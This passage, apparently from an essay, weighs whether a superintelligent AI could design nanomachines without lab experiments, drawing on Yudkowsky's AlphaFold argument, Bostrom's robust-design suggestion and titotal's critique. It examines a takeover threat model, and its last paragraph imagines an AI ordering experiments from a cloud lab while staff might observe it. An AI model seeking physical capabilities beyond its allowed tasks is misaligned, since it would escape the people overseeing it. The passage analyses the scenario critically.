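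*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI can learn from less data than people need, but still needs some. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have thoroughly tested every part. Nobody has a comparable set of tested parts for a new kind of nanomachine, so someone would have to make the molecules and measure how they behave. The post accepts that the laws of physics are known, but says that computers can't apply them exactly to a system as large as a nanomachine.

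Yudkowsky answered that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, later did this for a great many proteins. He added that a nanomachine designer would have an easier task in one respect, since it could choose proteins that fold especially predictably.

AlphaFold is a good warning against assuming that a problem will always need experiments. It spared scientists many experiments, but it did so by learning from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about 50 years. Brad Ringeisen, who runs a genomics institute in California, told Scientific American that this large, carefully checked collection allowed AlphaFold to work. No such collection exists for self-copying nanomachines. AlphaFold also predicts a protein's shape,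 which is only part of knowing what the protein will do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Timothy Lee of Understanding AI that a more intelligent designer could avoid experiments in a different way, by searching a huge range of designs for one that would work even if some measurements were wrong. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without careful measuring. Engineers do something similar when they make a bridge much stronger than their calculations require, but they know how large the safety margin should be because they have tested a great deal of steel. A designer with no measurements of a new material can't tell whether a 50% margin is large enough.

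One critic of the scenario, titotal, is a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines a version that uses diamond-like materials and reviews how far laboratory research had got. One reader objected that the evidence had little bearing on what a superintelligence could do. titotal replied that the investigation covered one proposed method and wasn't meant to refute worries about AI as a whole. The reader has a point, since human progress in a small field doesn't set a limit for every possible learner. But Yudkowsky's claim needs positive evidence too, and success at predicting shapes from a large body of existing data is very different from building a new kind of machine at the first attempt.

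The post on nanobots expects the barrier to delay an AI but not to stop it permanently. According to the post, an AI would need help from leading laboratories for at least several more years, though better robots or more automated production could change this. Ginkgo already lets scientists anywhere submit an experiment online and pay to have its machines run it. An AI could use such a service without owning a laboratory, but it would still have to wait for each result, and the company's staff could see what it was ordering.
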